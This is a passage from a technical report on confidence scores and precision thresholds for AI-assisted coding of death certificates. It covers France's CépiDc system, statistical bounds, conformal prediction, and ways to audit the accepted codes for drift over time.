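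Temperature scaling can change the order of records when there are more than two options, and the new order is not necessarily better. In the entropy example, the best codes for the two records had probabilities of 0.55 (against one alternative) and 0.60 (against forty). At a temperature of 2, these fall to 0.53 and 0.16, so the first record now ranks far above the second.

A reliable improvement in ranking usually requires information that the raw score lacks. Suppose 1,000 codes all have a raw score of 0.95. Of these, 600 are for cancers and 98 percent correct, while 400 are for accidents and 70 percent correct. Any function of the raw score alone gives all 1,000 codes the same value, about 0.87 if it is calibrated, so the office must accept all or none. If the function also uses the type of death, the office can accept just the 600 cancer codes, with 12 errors.

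Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared recalibration with a score that uses more information. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, answered trivia questions and then classified each answer as true or false. The raw confidence was the model's probability for "True" relative to "False". They fitted the logistic correction on 500 questions from TriviaQA and tested it on 1,784 answers to other questions.

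They also trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model that read each question and answer and learned from 8,000 marked examples. The table includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better.

| Confidence score | Brier score | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judgement | 0.314 | 0.779 |
| Judgement after logistic scaling | 0.189 | 0.779 |
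| Trained selector after logistic scaling | 0.154 | 0.852 |

Logistic scaling greatly improved the probabilities but left the ranking unchanged, while the selector improved both. The number of marked examples does not explain the selector's advantage, because fitting the logistic scaling to the same 8,000 examples also left the AUC-ROC at 0.779.

The difference in ranking had a large effect on which answers were accepted. Over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the recalibrated judgement accepted an average of 20.2 percent of answers, and 23.0 percent of those were wrong. The selector accepted 30.9 percent, and 14.5 percent of those were wrong. At 0.85, the recalibrated judgement accepted only two of 2,000 answers.

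Both methods did badly when Terven and colleagues applied them to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without refitting the correction. At a threshold of 0.65, more than 65 percent of the accepted answers should have been right, but with the recalibrated judgement only 37 percent were. Under a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers, both methods scored worse than a system that never answers, although the selector came closer to matching it.

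Strict marking accounts for some of this failure. The marking program required an exact match with a listed answer, and a partial human review found 19 correct answers on NQ-Open that it had marked as wrong. With the review's corrections, the selector scored about the same as it would have by never answering. A hospital that used a score correction fitted on another hospital's notes would face a similar risk, because the meaning of a raw score can differ between hospitals.

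A method for childhood cancer reports estimated the probability of a correct code with Bayes' theorem:

P(correct | y) = P(y | correct) P(correct) / [P(y | correct) P(correct) + P(y | wrong) P(wrong)]

Here y stands for the model's output probabilities. If 90 percent of codes are right and an output is four times as common among right codes as among wrong ones, the formula gives 3.6 / 3.7, or 0.97. Yoon, Peluso and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports*, used the formula with a classifier on 29,206 reports from six American state registries. With a threshold of 0.9, the system deferred 14.8 percent of reports. Micro-F1 was 0.987 on the remaining reports, compared with 0.936 on all reports.

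Deferral rates were much higher for rare cancers. The system deferred 11 percent of reports for the most common code, a type of leukaemia with 8,042 reports, but 55 percent for a related code with only 137 reports. For unspecified lymphomas, F1 was only 0.25 even after the deferrals. Yoon and colleagues call their threshold "entirely arbitrary" and leave registries to decide how many errors they can tolerate.

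### How France codes its death certificates

CépiDc, the French centre where Falissard and colleagues tested a threshold on generated codes, now combines rules software, human coders and neural networks trained on past certificates to code causes of death (Coudin and Robert, 2024, *Les statistiques sur les causes de décès*). European law gives each country 24 months from the end of a year to submit its data for that year.

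The centre turned to neural networks because it had too few coders. Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023) report in *Combining a deep-learning-based approach, rule-based automated expert system ...* that the rules software could not code 38 percent of certificates for 2018 and 2019. AI coded 34 percent of all certificates for those years, and human coders coded 3 percent.

For deaths in 2023, people did much more of the work. The table gives the figures from Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023*:

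| Source of the code | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules software | 399,000 | 62% |
| AI | 133,000 | 21% |
| Human coders | 95,000 | 15% |
| No certificate received | 13,000 | 2% |

The rules software, Iris/Muse, processes every certificate first. Iris looks up the doctor's words in a dictionary of medical terms, and Muse applies the WHO rules to select the underlying cause. Most failures occur because a phrase isn't in the dictionary.

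A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, codes the certificates that the software rejects. It has 142 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and CépiDc trained it on 5.9 million certificates. Its input is the text of each line, along with the person's sex and age group, the year, the version of the form and the apparent circumstances of death. It outputs the codes for each line, then the underlying cause.

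In one example, the death certificate of a 55-year-old woman lists cardiorespiratory arrest, pleural effusion, lung metastases and breast cancer. The correct output is R09.2, J90, C78.0 and C50.9, then C50.9 again as the underlying cause. Each ICD-10 code is one token, so the transformer gives the underlying cause a single probability. Each code's probability is conditional on the codes before it, so if the model misreads a line, it can give a high probability to the wrong underlying cause.

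A second neural network picks the final answer from up to four candidates. Three are the transformer's most probable underlying causes, and the fourth is the cause that Muse selects from the transformer's codes. On test certificates that the rules software could not code, the second network raised agreement with the human coder's full code from 79.2 percent, using the transformer's first choice, to 81.7 percent.

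An agreement rate of 82 percent is too low for CépiDc to accept every AI code, so it needs to identify the certificates on which the AI's code is most likely to differ from a coder's.

### Predicting agreement with a human coder

CépiDc computes its confidence score with a linear probability model, which is an ordinary linear regression with an outcome of 1 or 0. The outcome is 1 if the AI's underlying cause is exactly the code that a human coder chose. In simplified form, the model is

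score = b₀ + b₁p₁ + b₂(p₁ − p₂) + b₃A + b₄M + length + category + other details

Here p₁ is the transformer's probability for the underlying cause it predicts, and p₂ is its probability for the runner-up. A indicates whether the transformer and the rules agree, and M whether Muse could determine a cause. Length covers the numbers of words and codes, with squared and cubed terms so that its effect can be nonlinear. Category is the predicted group of causes on the European shortlist, a standard grouping for death statistics. The other details are sex, age group and whether the certificate was on paper.

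Boulet and colleagues describe a version fitted on 50,000 manually coded certificates from 2020 and 2021. The predicted category is by far the most informative variable. This is consistent with the large differences in accuracy that Falissard and colleagues and Coutinho and colleagues found between types of death.

The adjusted R² is only about 20 percent. In a linear regression with a 0-or-1 outcome, R² equals the average score of the right predictions minus the average score of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, an R² of 0.20 implies an average score of about 0.84 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, so the scores of the two groups must overlap heavily. The regression's accuracy of about 80 percent is not very reassuring, because predicting agreement for every certificate would do about as well.

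Even a score this weak can save a lot of manual coding. In a simulation on deaths from 2016 and 2017, Zambetta and colleagues found that the AI's code matched the coder's in 82 percent of cases. Coding the lowest-scoring 25 percent by hand raised agreement to 91 percent. They estimate that random selection would have required coding more than 40 percent by hand. Simple arithmetic gives 50 percent, because reaching 91 percent meant correcting half of the errors, and a random sample would have to include half of the cases to catch that many.

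The score still misses many errors. The lowest-scoring quarter of certificates contained only half of them. From the same figures, about 36 percent of the codes in that quarter were wrong, compared with 12 percent in the other three quarters. A perfect score would have placed the same number of errors in the lowest-scoring 9 percent of certificates.

### Choosing certificates for people to code

CépiDc sets a precision target for each shortlist category instead of applying one threshold to all certificates. It sends coders the lowest-scoring certificates from the categories that miss their target. The precision calculation covers the whole category and counts certificates already coded by the rules software or by people as correct.

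If a is the share of a category that already has a code, and P is the precision of the AI on the rest, the precision of the whole category is

P_total = a + (1 − a)P

To reach a target P*, the AI's part therefore needs a precision of

(P* − a) / (1 − a)

If 700 of a category's 1,000 certificates already have correct codes, the AI needs to code only (0.97 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 90 percent of the other 300 correctly to reach 97 percent overall. If it codes 80 percent correctly, it makes 60 errors, and coders must correct 30 of them. To find those 30, they would have to review 150 certificates chosen at random, or 60 of the lowest-scoring certificates if half of those are wrong.

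CépiDc does not know how many errors the lowest-scoring certificates contain. It estimates this from older certificates that people have already coded, by simulating how precision in each category rises as people code more of them.

Certificates with the same predicted category get the same or nearly the same category term, so that term can't help rank them. Their order depends on the weaker variables, such as the transformer's probability and margin. The predicted category mainly determines how many certificates from each group people should code.

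For 2023, CépiDc raised the target in five steps as its coders had time:

| Precision target for every category | Additional certificates | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 9,519 | 9,519 |
| 95% | 4,599 | 14,118 |
| 96% | 7,743 | 21,861 |
| 96.5% | 5,907 | 27,768 |
| 97% | 6,686 | 34,454 |

Each further percentage point required coders to review more certificates than the last. Going from 94 to 95 percent required 4,599 more, and going from 96 to 97 percent required 12,593 more. More categories fall short as the target rises, and the remaining certificates have higher scores, so coders find fewer errors among them.

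The work was spread very unevenly across causes of death. CépiDc calculated that "other accidents" accounted for nearly a quarter of the certificates it needed to reach the 94 percent target. It needed none for cancers of the breast, lung and prostate, even to reach 97 percent.

People coded 95,000 certificates, about 47,000 of which came from random samples rather than targeting. Coders find fewer errors in random samples, but CépiDc needs them to measure accuracy without bias and to train the next version of the transformer. It excludes AI-coded certificates from the training data, which keeps the transformer from learning its own mistakes.

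Human coders also code some sensitive deaths regardless of their confidence score, including deaths with any mention of HIV, maternal deaths and many deaths of children under 15. A few errors in these groups could distort figures that matter for public health.

Boulet and colleagues estimate that coding a targeted certificate improved agreement 2.1 times as much as coding a random one. Their test results imply that the AI was wrong on about 18 of every 100 random certificates and 37 of every 100 chosen because their underlying cause was doubtful, so it had already coded most of the targeted certificates correctly.

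For 2018 and 2019, the advantage over random selection was a factor of 2.4. The earlier campaigns targeted only 90 and then 92.5 percent precision, so coders saw a smaller group of more doubtful cases. The transformer has also improved since then, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the higher target.

### A second score for the whole certificate

Researchers use the contributing causes of death as well as the underlying one, and the AI can get the underlying cause right while making mistakes elsewhere. CépiDc therefore introduced a second score for 2023, which predicts how closely the AI's whole sequence of codes matches the one a coder would have written.

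The measure of closeness is an adapted version of BLEU, which researchers originally designed for machine translation. BLEU compares single words and short runs of words with a reference translation. For each line of a certificate, CépiDc compares single codes and pairs of neighbouring codes. It takes the geometric mean of the two match rates and multiplies it by a penalty if the AI's sequence is too short:

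BLEU = penalty × √(match rate for codes × match rate for pairs)

The penalty is exp(1 − r/c) when the coder's sequence has more codes (r) than the AI's (c), and 1 otherwise.

CépiDc then takes a weighted average over the lines. The last line of the main part, which often contains the underlying cause, counts three times as much as each line above it. The separate part for other contributing conditions counts one third as much as one of those upper lines. With four lines in the main part, the weights, scaled to add up to 10, are about 1.6 for each of the first three lines, 4.7 for the last line and 0.5 for the other conditions.

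In one example, the AI coded the first three lines correctly but got the fourth wrong, and it omitted one of the four codes for the other conditions. The line scores were 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.6, which gives an overall score of about 0.5. The AI still identified the correct underlying cause, I25.9, so the certificate could easily have passed a check that scored only the underlying cause.

Calculating BLEU requires a coder's answer, which new certificates don't have. CépiDc therefore trained a small neural network on about 507,000 manually coded certificates to predict the BLEU score. Its inputs include the probability and margin for every code in the sequence, the length of the certificate, the person's age and sex, and the place of death. The network also uses the transformer's internal representations of the text and the codes, which the linear model for the underlying cause does not use.

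The test measured how many of the 10 percent of certificates with the lowest true BLEU scores the network could find. Choosing 10 percent of all certificates at random would find 10 percent of this group. A Tobit model, a regression for outcomes that pile up at a limit (here a perfect score of 1), found 28 percent. The neural network found 46 percent, so it still missed more than half of the worst certificates.

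This score had no precision target. CépiDc selected 10,296 certificates, the number it thought its coders could handle, and divided them into four batches. The coders ran out of time for the last batch, so its certificates kept the AI's codes.

The second score revealed problems that the first did not. Suicides and transport accidents needed no targeted coding of the underlying cause, even to reach 97 percent precision. But when coders worked through the certificates with low predicted BLEU, the share of certificates with a perfect sequence rose by 10 percentage points for suicides and 11 for transport accidents. These certificates often describe injuries as well as the event that caused them, which may explain why the full sequence is harder to code.

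The AI alone reproduced the coder's whole sequence for 56.4 percent of the test certificates that the rules software could not code. After all the manual coding, the figure was 74.9 percent.

### What 97 percent precision means here

In the French targets, precision means agreement with a traditional campaign, in which the rules software and human coders would have assigned all the codes. It does not measure whether a code is medically right, and the reference codes contain errors. Agreement is a sensible aim for a statistical series, because a change in coding method could otherwise look like a change in causes of death.

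The headline figures also include certificates on which disagreement was impossible. Boulet and colleagues simulated the 2023 campaign on 958,679 certificates with known codes. The rules software had coded 59 percent of them, and these match a traditional campaign by definition. The simulation also counts every certificate that people would have coded in 2023 as a match. All the disagreements therefore lie among the 246,509 certificates left to the AI, which makes it possible to calculate the AI's own rate:

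| Test certificates | Same full code | Same shortlist category |
|---|---|---|
| All certificates | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Certificates the rules software could not code | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Certificates left to the AI (calculated) | 87% | 92% |

About one in eight of the codes accepted from the AI would have differed from a coder's choice. This is consistent with the method, which sets targets only for whole categories and at the shortlist level, but the error rate is much higher than a reader would expect from "97 percent precision". Researchers can account for it because the national health database records whether each code came from the rules software, a person or the AI.

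Some rules-coded certificates are coded incorrectly, although the targeting formula assumes an error rate of zero. CépiDc's staff checked 3,843 of them that met criteria for likely problems and changed the underlying cause in 39 percent. The error rate among all rules-coded certificates must be far lower, because this sample was selected for likely problems.

CépiDc did not refit the linear confidence model for the 2023 campaign. It has retrained the transformer since fitting that model, so the relation between the transformer's probabilities and its accuracy may have changed. A uniform change would not affect the ranking, but it could make the estimated number of certificates too low.

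CépiDc chose certificates using the transformer from the previous year's campaign, then retrained it in March 2025 before generating the final codes. For some certificates, the published code may therefore differ from the one that was given a confidence score.

In the simulation, 11 categories missed the 97 percent target, compared with 34 in the previous campaign. Diseases of the blood, deaths of undetermined intent and "other external causes" were below 95 percent. Boulet and colleagues suggest that chance and movements between categories may be responsible. They have not calculated standard errors, so it is unclear how many of the 11 missed the target by chance.

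Meeting a precision target does not ensure an accurate count. The ratio between the number of deaths a system assigns to a category and the number a traditional campaign would assign is

assigned deaths / reference deaths = recall / precision

For congenital malformations, precision was 99.2 percent and recall 95.5 percent. The system therefore assigned 2,395 deaths to this chapter instead of 2,489, a shortfall of 3.8 percent. Sending coders more of the low-scoring certificates from this chapter would barely help, because the system assigned the missing deaths to other chapters.

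Among the shortlist categories, "other external causes" had the largest shortfall, at 6.3 percent. That shortfall was 10 percent in the 2022 campaign and 37 percent in 2018 and 2019, so the extra manual coding and better models have helped a great deal. The count of dementia deaths was 2 percent too high.

CépiDc looks directly for missed deaths from tuberculosis and drug dependence. Coders review every certificate for which the transformer's output includes tuberculosis but the final underlying cause is something else. They also review those for which the transformer predicts drug dependence as the underlying cause but the final cause differs. For 2023, these two rules required only 392 reviews.

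## Whether a promised precision holds on new records

An office chooses its threshold using old records and then applies it to new ones. Precision may be lower on the new records, either because the old sample happened to contain few errors or because the new records differ from the old ones. A statistical bound can allow for chance in the old sample, but detecting a change in the records requires continued checking.

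### How many checked codes a claim needs

Suppose exactly 95 percent of a model's accepted codes are right. The chance that 59 randomly chosen ones contain no error is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. An office that checks 59 accepted codes and finds no error can therefore claim a precision of at least 95 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a lower precision would produce such a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. The same claim for 99 percent precision needs 299 accepted codes without an error. Each error found raises the number:

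| Errors found | Needed for 95% precision | Needed for 97% | Needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 157 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 208 | 628 |

These numbers come from the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. If k of n accepted codes are wrong, the bound is the error rate at which a sample of n codes would have only a 5 percent chance of containing k errors or fewer. Only accepted codes count towards n, so with a threshold that accepts 40 percent of records, the office needs about 750 records with reference codes to get 299 accepted ones.

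A measured precision equal to the target does not show that new records will meet it. Among the 10,000 invented death certificates used earlier, a threshold of 0.80 accepted 7,500 codes, of which 97.0 percent were correct. The upper bound on their error rate is 3.3 percent, but a claim of 97 percent precision allows only 3 percent, so these records do not support it. On new certificates of the same kind, precision is about as likely to be below 97 percent as above it.

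Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often a threshold misses its accuracy target on new cases, using models that choose one of several options and return a probability for each. They repeatedly drew a calibration sample (cases with known answers, used to set the threshold) and took the loosest threshold whose accuracy on that sample reached the target. In 147 of 190 evaluations, thresholds chosen this way missed the target too often. A procedure called Learn then Test, which uses a confidence bound, stayed within its limit in all 190.

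### Trying many thresholds on the same records

A 95 percent bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong for one threshold. An office that tries 20 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes risks a false pass on each of them. If the tests were independent and every threshold were slightly too loose, the chance of at least one false pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same records, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5 percent.

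The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent among the thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each test may be wrong only 0.05 percent of the time, and supporting 99 percent precision requires an error-free sample of 757 codes instead of 299.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative called fixed-sequence testing, which lets each test use the full 5 percent. The office must fix the order of the thresholds before it looks at the results. It tests the strictest threshold first, moves to looser ones, and stops at the first failure. It can end up with a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

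Stopping at the first failure can miss a threshold that would have passed. In the earlier example of a misread local abbreviation, the codes scoring above 0.999 included 12 errors and 288 correct codes. A sequence of tests starting at 0.999 would fail its first test for 97 percent precision and accept no threshold, although 0.97 passes easily. The office could start at a looser threshold chosen beforehand, or divide the 5 percent among several starting points.

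### From any score to a threshold with a bound

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, turn these ideas into a procedure that works with any confidence score. In terms of medical coding, it has four steps:

1. Score the model's codes on held-out records and mark each one right or wrong, as for an ordinary sweep.
2. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the marks.
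3. For each threshold, count the accepted codes and the errors among them. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate with confidence 1 − δ/K, where δ is the acceptable chance of a false claim, such as 0.05.
4. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target error rate. If none passes, report that the target is unattainable.

The next table shows the results of applying the procedure to the invented certificates. It includes only the four strictest thresholds, but the last column accounts for all seven in the original sweep.

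| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper bound, one threshold | Upper bound, seven thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 12 | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.59% |
| 0.97 | 6,000 | 34 | 0.57% | 0.75% | 0.85% |
| 0.90 | 7,000 | 74 | 1.06% | 1.28% | 1.40% |
| 0.80 | 7,500 | 224 | 2.99% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

For 97 percent precision, the office should use a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.80, which means 500 fewer automatic acceptances. For 99 percent, it should use 0.97. Correcting for seven thresholds changes neither choice because the sample is large.

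Dong and Shinnou also tried a simpler bound, due to Hoeffding, which adds a margin to the measured error rate:

k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here γ is the chance of error allowed for that threshold. The formula is a poor choice for strict precision targets. When none of the accepted codes is wrong and γ = 0.05, it needs 600 accepted codes to support 95 percent precision and 14,979 to support 99 percent. Clopper-Pearson needs 59 and 299.

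They tested the procedure on seven open-weight models and two sets of general-knowledge questions. The score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. They split the questions in half at random 100 times, chose a threshold on one half and measured the error rate on the other. The table gives some results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, for a target error rate of 5 percent with the Clopper-Pearson bound. The last two columns average only the splits in which a threshold passed.

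| Model | Error rate with no threshold | Splits with no passing threshold | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 0 | 66.1% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 0 | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 86 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 100 | – | – |

The two better models average below 5 percent, but the guarantee concerns how often a single split exceeds that target. The LLaMA error rate averaged 4.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the results are normally distributed, about one split in eight exceeded 5 percent. Some of that spread is chance variation in the test half, so these splits do not prove that the bound failed.

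The experiments also depart from the theory. Dong and Shinnou gave every threshold the full 5 percent, saying they were using fixed-sequence testing, but their algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the loosest that passes, even if a stricter one failed. Brom and Weigang prove that the two methods agree unless a threshold passes after a stricter one has failed. An office can run both on its own records and see whether they choose the same threshold. In Brom and Weigang's 190 evaluations, a Bayesian rule that also keeps the loosest passing threshold accepted more cases than Learn then Test in 128 and fewer in none. However, it has no comparable guarantee.

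With Vicuna-13B, only 14 of 100 splits produced a threshold, and the average error rate on the test halves was above the target. The calibration halves of those 14 splits probably happened to contain few errors. An office that keeps redrawing its sample until a threshold passes runs the same risk, because it is selecting samples that have few errors by chance.

### What a poor score costs

The bound stays valid even if the confidence score is poor, but the system accepts fewer codes. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered school science questions with a target error rate of 10 percent. The system accepted 84.9 percent of the answers when the score was the log-probability of the chosen option, but only 5.0 percent when the score came from a small classifier trained to predict correctness. If the score were unrelated to correctness, a model that is wrong on 19 percent of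 certificates would not meet a 97 percent precision target at any threshold.

Even a perfect confidence score can't replace information missing from the record. If a group of notes doesn't specify the type of heart failure, and 60 percent of those patients have the systolic kind, no model can code the group with more than 60 percent precision. Brom and Weigang prove a general version of this limit. The office can raise the limit by adding information, such as the result of a heart scan, or by asking for a less specific code. It could accept the first three characters automatically and leave the rest to a coder.

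### Sets that contain the right code

Conformal prediction instead guarantees that a set of codes contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. For each calibration record, the office subtracts the model's probability for the reference code from 1. With 999 records and a 90 percent target, the limit is the 900th smallest of these values. The set for a new record includes every code whose value, calculated the same way, is at or below that limit. In this literature, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer. It is called "set coverage" below to distinguish it from the share of records accepted.

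Coutinho and colleagues built such sets for Portuguese death certificates with a target of 90 percent. The large majority of sets contained a single code, for both the generative model and the retrained classifier. They suggest this could suit an office where coders review only some certificates.

Coverage of 90 percent across all sets does not guarantee that 90 percent of single-code sets are right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sets contain one code, and 704 of those codes are right. If 196 of the other 200 sets include the right code, overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, but the precision of the single codes is 88 percent. With the same overall coverage and number of single-code sets, that precision could be anywhere from 87.5 to 100 percent. An office that wants to accept single-code sets automatically has to measure their precision separately and put a bound on it, as with any other threshold.

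The larger sets give the coder a short list, but about one set in ten, of any size, lacks the right code, and these sets are not marked. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is unclear how a person should best use a prediction set. A coder who treats the list as complete will pick a wrong code whenever the right one is missing.

A stricter target reduces that risk, but Coutinho and colleagues found that it made the sets much larger. Their scoring method may be part of the reason, since it gives zero probability to every code outside the ten sampled titles. If the right code is missing from the sample for more than 5 percent of certificates, no set built from these probabilities can reach 95 percent coverage without including every code.

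A correction can also reach its target without improving the model's probabilities. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of models for detecting eye disease, one model's uncorrected prediction sets contained the right answer at most 0.2 percent of the time. The conformal correction brought coverage close to the target but did not change the probabilities.

For hospital records with several codes, set coverage can mean recall. *THCM-CAL* (2025) reports that its sets captured 90.1 percent of the true ICD codes in MIMIC-III, but such sets could still contain many wrong codes. Learn then Test can instead bound the share of wrong codes, and Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrate this on images that contain several objects. They calculate the share of wrong labels for each image, then average over images. If one record has one code, which is wrong, and another has nine codes, all correct,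 the average error is 50 percent, although only one code in ten is wrong. An office should decide which of these two error rates it means. It should also treat each record, rather than each code, as one piece of evidence, because one misread diagnosis can cause several wrong codes.

An office with a fixed number of coders might prefer to choose what share of records to accept and then ask how precise the accepted codes will be. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to question answering. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its lower limit on precision is recall divided by the share of answers accepted. In the invented example, this equals the 99.4 percent already measured at a threshold of 0.97. The formula treats the accuracy measured on the calibration sample as the true accuracy, so the result is closer to an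 estimate than to a bound with a stated confidence.

### Guarantees for groups of records

A precision bound for all records together can fail if the mix of records changes. Suppose a statistical office sets its threshold in a normal year and then receives many more records of deaths from accidents and violence. The model codes these much less accurately than cancer deaths, so overall precision falls even if its accuracy within each group stays the same.

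Salem and colleagues tested this with science questions they had divided into easy, medium and hard. They set one threshold using equal numbers of each, then applied it to a mixture in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10 percent target in 47 percent of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the target in any trial. The researchers had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used a different model's confidence instead, the error rate with a single threshold still exceeded the target in 31 to 39 percent of trials across three models.

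Even when each group has its own bound, some of the bounds may be wrong. To be 95 percent confident that all of them hold, the office has to divide the 5 percent chance of error among the groups. Salem and colleagues did this for a hierarchy of five groups, and coverage fell from 84.9 to 47.8 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5 to 47.5 percent for Llama. For Qwen, the correction caused less than a third of the drop, since coverage was already down to 58.4 percent without it. Most of the loss came from applying the more specific groups' thresholds first, which left mainly difficult questions for the broader groups.

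Small groups may have too few accepted answers to support a promised precision. Salem and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions. But if a 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails is split equally among five groups, each group needs at least 44 accepted answers, even with no errors, to show that its error rate is at most 10 percent. If the 5 percent is split among 22 ICD chapters, each chapter would need at least 200 accepted codes, even with no errors, to support 97 percent precision. The Portuguese test set had only four certificates in the pregnancy chapter and eight in the newborn chapter.

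The office does not have enough data to guarantee 97 percent precision for every code. The Portuguese data contain 3,644 codes, and supporting that precision for all of them at once would require 368 error-free acceptances per code, or about 1.3 million in total. The main dataset has only 843,103 certificates, and training the model requires most of them.

The same shortage affects conformal sets. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes that in two large collections of plant and animal photographs, the median species had only two or three examples left for calibration. A single threshold for all species left out the rare ones too often. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) describes how separate thresholds based on few examples are erratic and often produce very large sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) offers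 a compromise between shared and separate thresholds, but its guarantee holds only on average over all records.

Some methods use information from similar classes. When a species has no calibration data, *Predicted Class Correction* estimates its adjustment from its description and from species that have data. A coding office could try this with related ICD codes, but the precision for the rare code would then be predicted, not tested. If the office wants an assurance about a group of records, the group has to be large enough to test, and the office has to be able to identify its records before a person codes them. It can do this by age, specialty or the code the model assigned, but not by the true code.

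### When the new records are different

All these guarantees assume that old and new records are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The model, the prompt and the coding rules also have to stay the same. A random split of old records meets the exchangeability assumption automatically, so testing on one can make a system look more reliable than it will be on next year's records.

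Coutinho and colleagues measured the 80.6 percent accuracy on such a random split of certificates from 2014 to mid-2021. On 57,089 certificates from the last six months of 2021, accuracy was 74.7 percent, so the error rate rose by almost a third. Accuracy fell only from 90.7 to 88.4 percent for cancers, but from 78.4 to 69.6 percent for diseases of the circulatory system, the largest chapter.

The later accuracy excludes the 71 certificates with new codes. The model got only one of these right. They were too few to affect the overall figure much, but a bound calculated on earlier records cannot account for such codes. COVID-19 was easier because the training data already included more than a year of cases, and the model missed very few later cases.

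Coutinho and colleagues did not test a confidence threshold on the later certificates, so it is unclear how many of the extra errors had high scores. In the invented office, the same fall in accuracy would add 590 errors per 10,000 certificates. If all of them scored below 0.90, they would go to the coders, who would correct them. If a quarter scored above it, and the number of accepted codes stayed at 7,000, the accepted errors would rise from 74 to about 222. Precision would then be 96.8 percent, below the 97 percent target, even though the original bound met that target by a wide margin.

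A change in the prompt, the language or the quality of typing can make a threshold as unreliable as the passage of time can. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with one prompt, then changed the prompt so that the model reasoned before answering. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3 to 20.3 percent. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7 percent, but coverage fell from 67.4 to 36.0 percent. Brom and Weigang set thresholds for Jev, a commercial model, on English requests to voice assistants. The thresholds met a 95 percent accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. A guarantee based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing mistakes.

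Errors in the reference codes can instead make the system too cautious, because many correct answers then look like errors. When Salem and colleagues randomly mislabeled 5 percent of the calibration answers, coverage fell from 84.9 to 56.6 percent, and with 10 percent mislabeled it fell to 8.5 percent. If the model has learned the coders' mistakes, however, the bound will hold for agreement with the coders but not for true precision.

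### Auditing accepted records

Blind recoding of a random sample of accepted records gives an estimate of true precision, and the office can detect a loss of precision by repeating it regularly. Checking the deferred records is no substitute, because the errors that lower precision are in records above the threshold. The office should sample records from every week and every source.

Suppose the office audits 300 accepted codes a month and raises an alarm if it finds seven or more errors. If precision is still 99 percent, the chance of a false alarm is 3.3 percent. If precision has fallen to 97 percent, the chance of an alarm is about 80 percent, so the office will usually notice within a month or two. A sample of 50 would contain an average of 0.5 errors at 99 percent precision and 1.5 at 97 percent, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

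Repeated checks create the same problem as repeated thresholds. A false alarm rate of 3.3 percent per month gives about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm over twelve months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often the office checks the results. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method in which the office calculates an ordinary upper bound on the original error rate and uses a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound on the error rate since the system went into use. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, the model has almost certainly become less accurate.

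The running error rate in such tests is often an average since the start, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), so a long good period can hide a recent failure. If the error rate is 1 percent for twelve months and then 5 percent for one month, the average is only 1.3 percent. An office should therefore also look separately at recent months and at any new code list, form or hospital.

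Watching for changes in the text or in the distribution of scores is cheaper, because neither requires a coder. But such detectors can miss harmful changes or react to harmless ones, as *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) notes. A new certificate layout might set off an alarm without affecting any codes. If the WHO changed a rule for choosing the underlying cause, the model would give wrong answers even though the certificates looked the same.

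An alarm does not have to stop all automatic coding. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks many candidate thresholds at once and marks those that no longer meet the target. The office could move to a stricter threshold that still meets the target, if there is one.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

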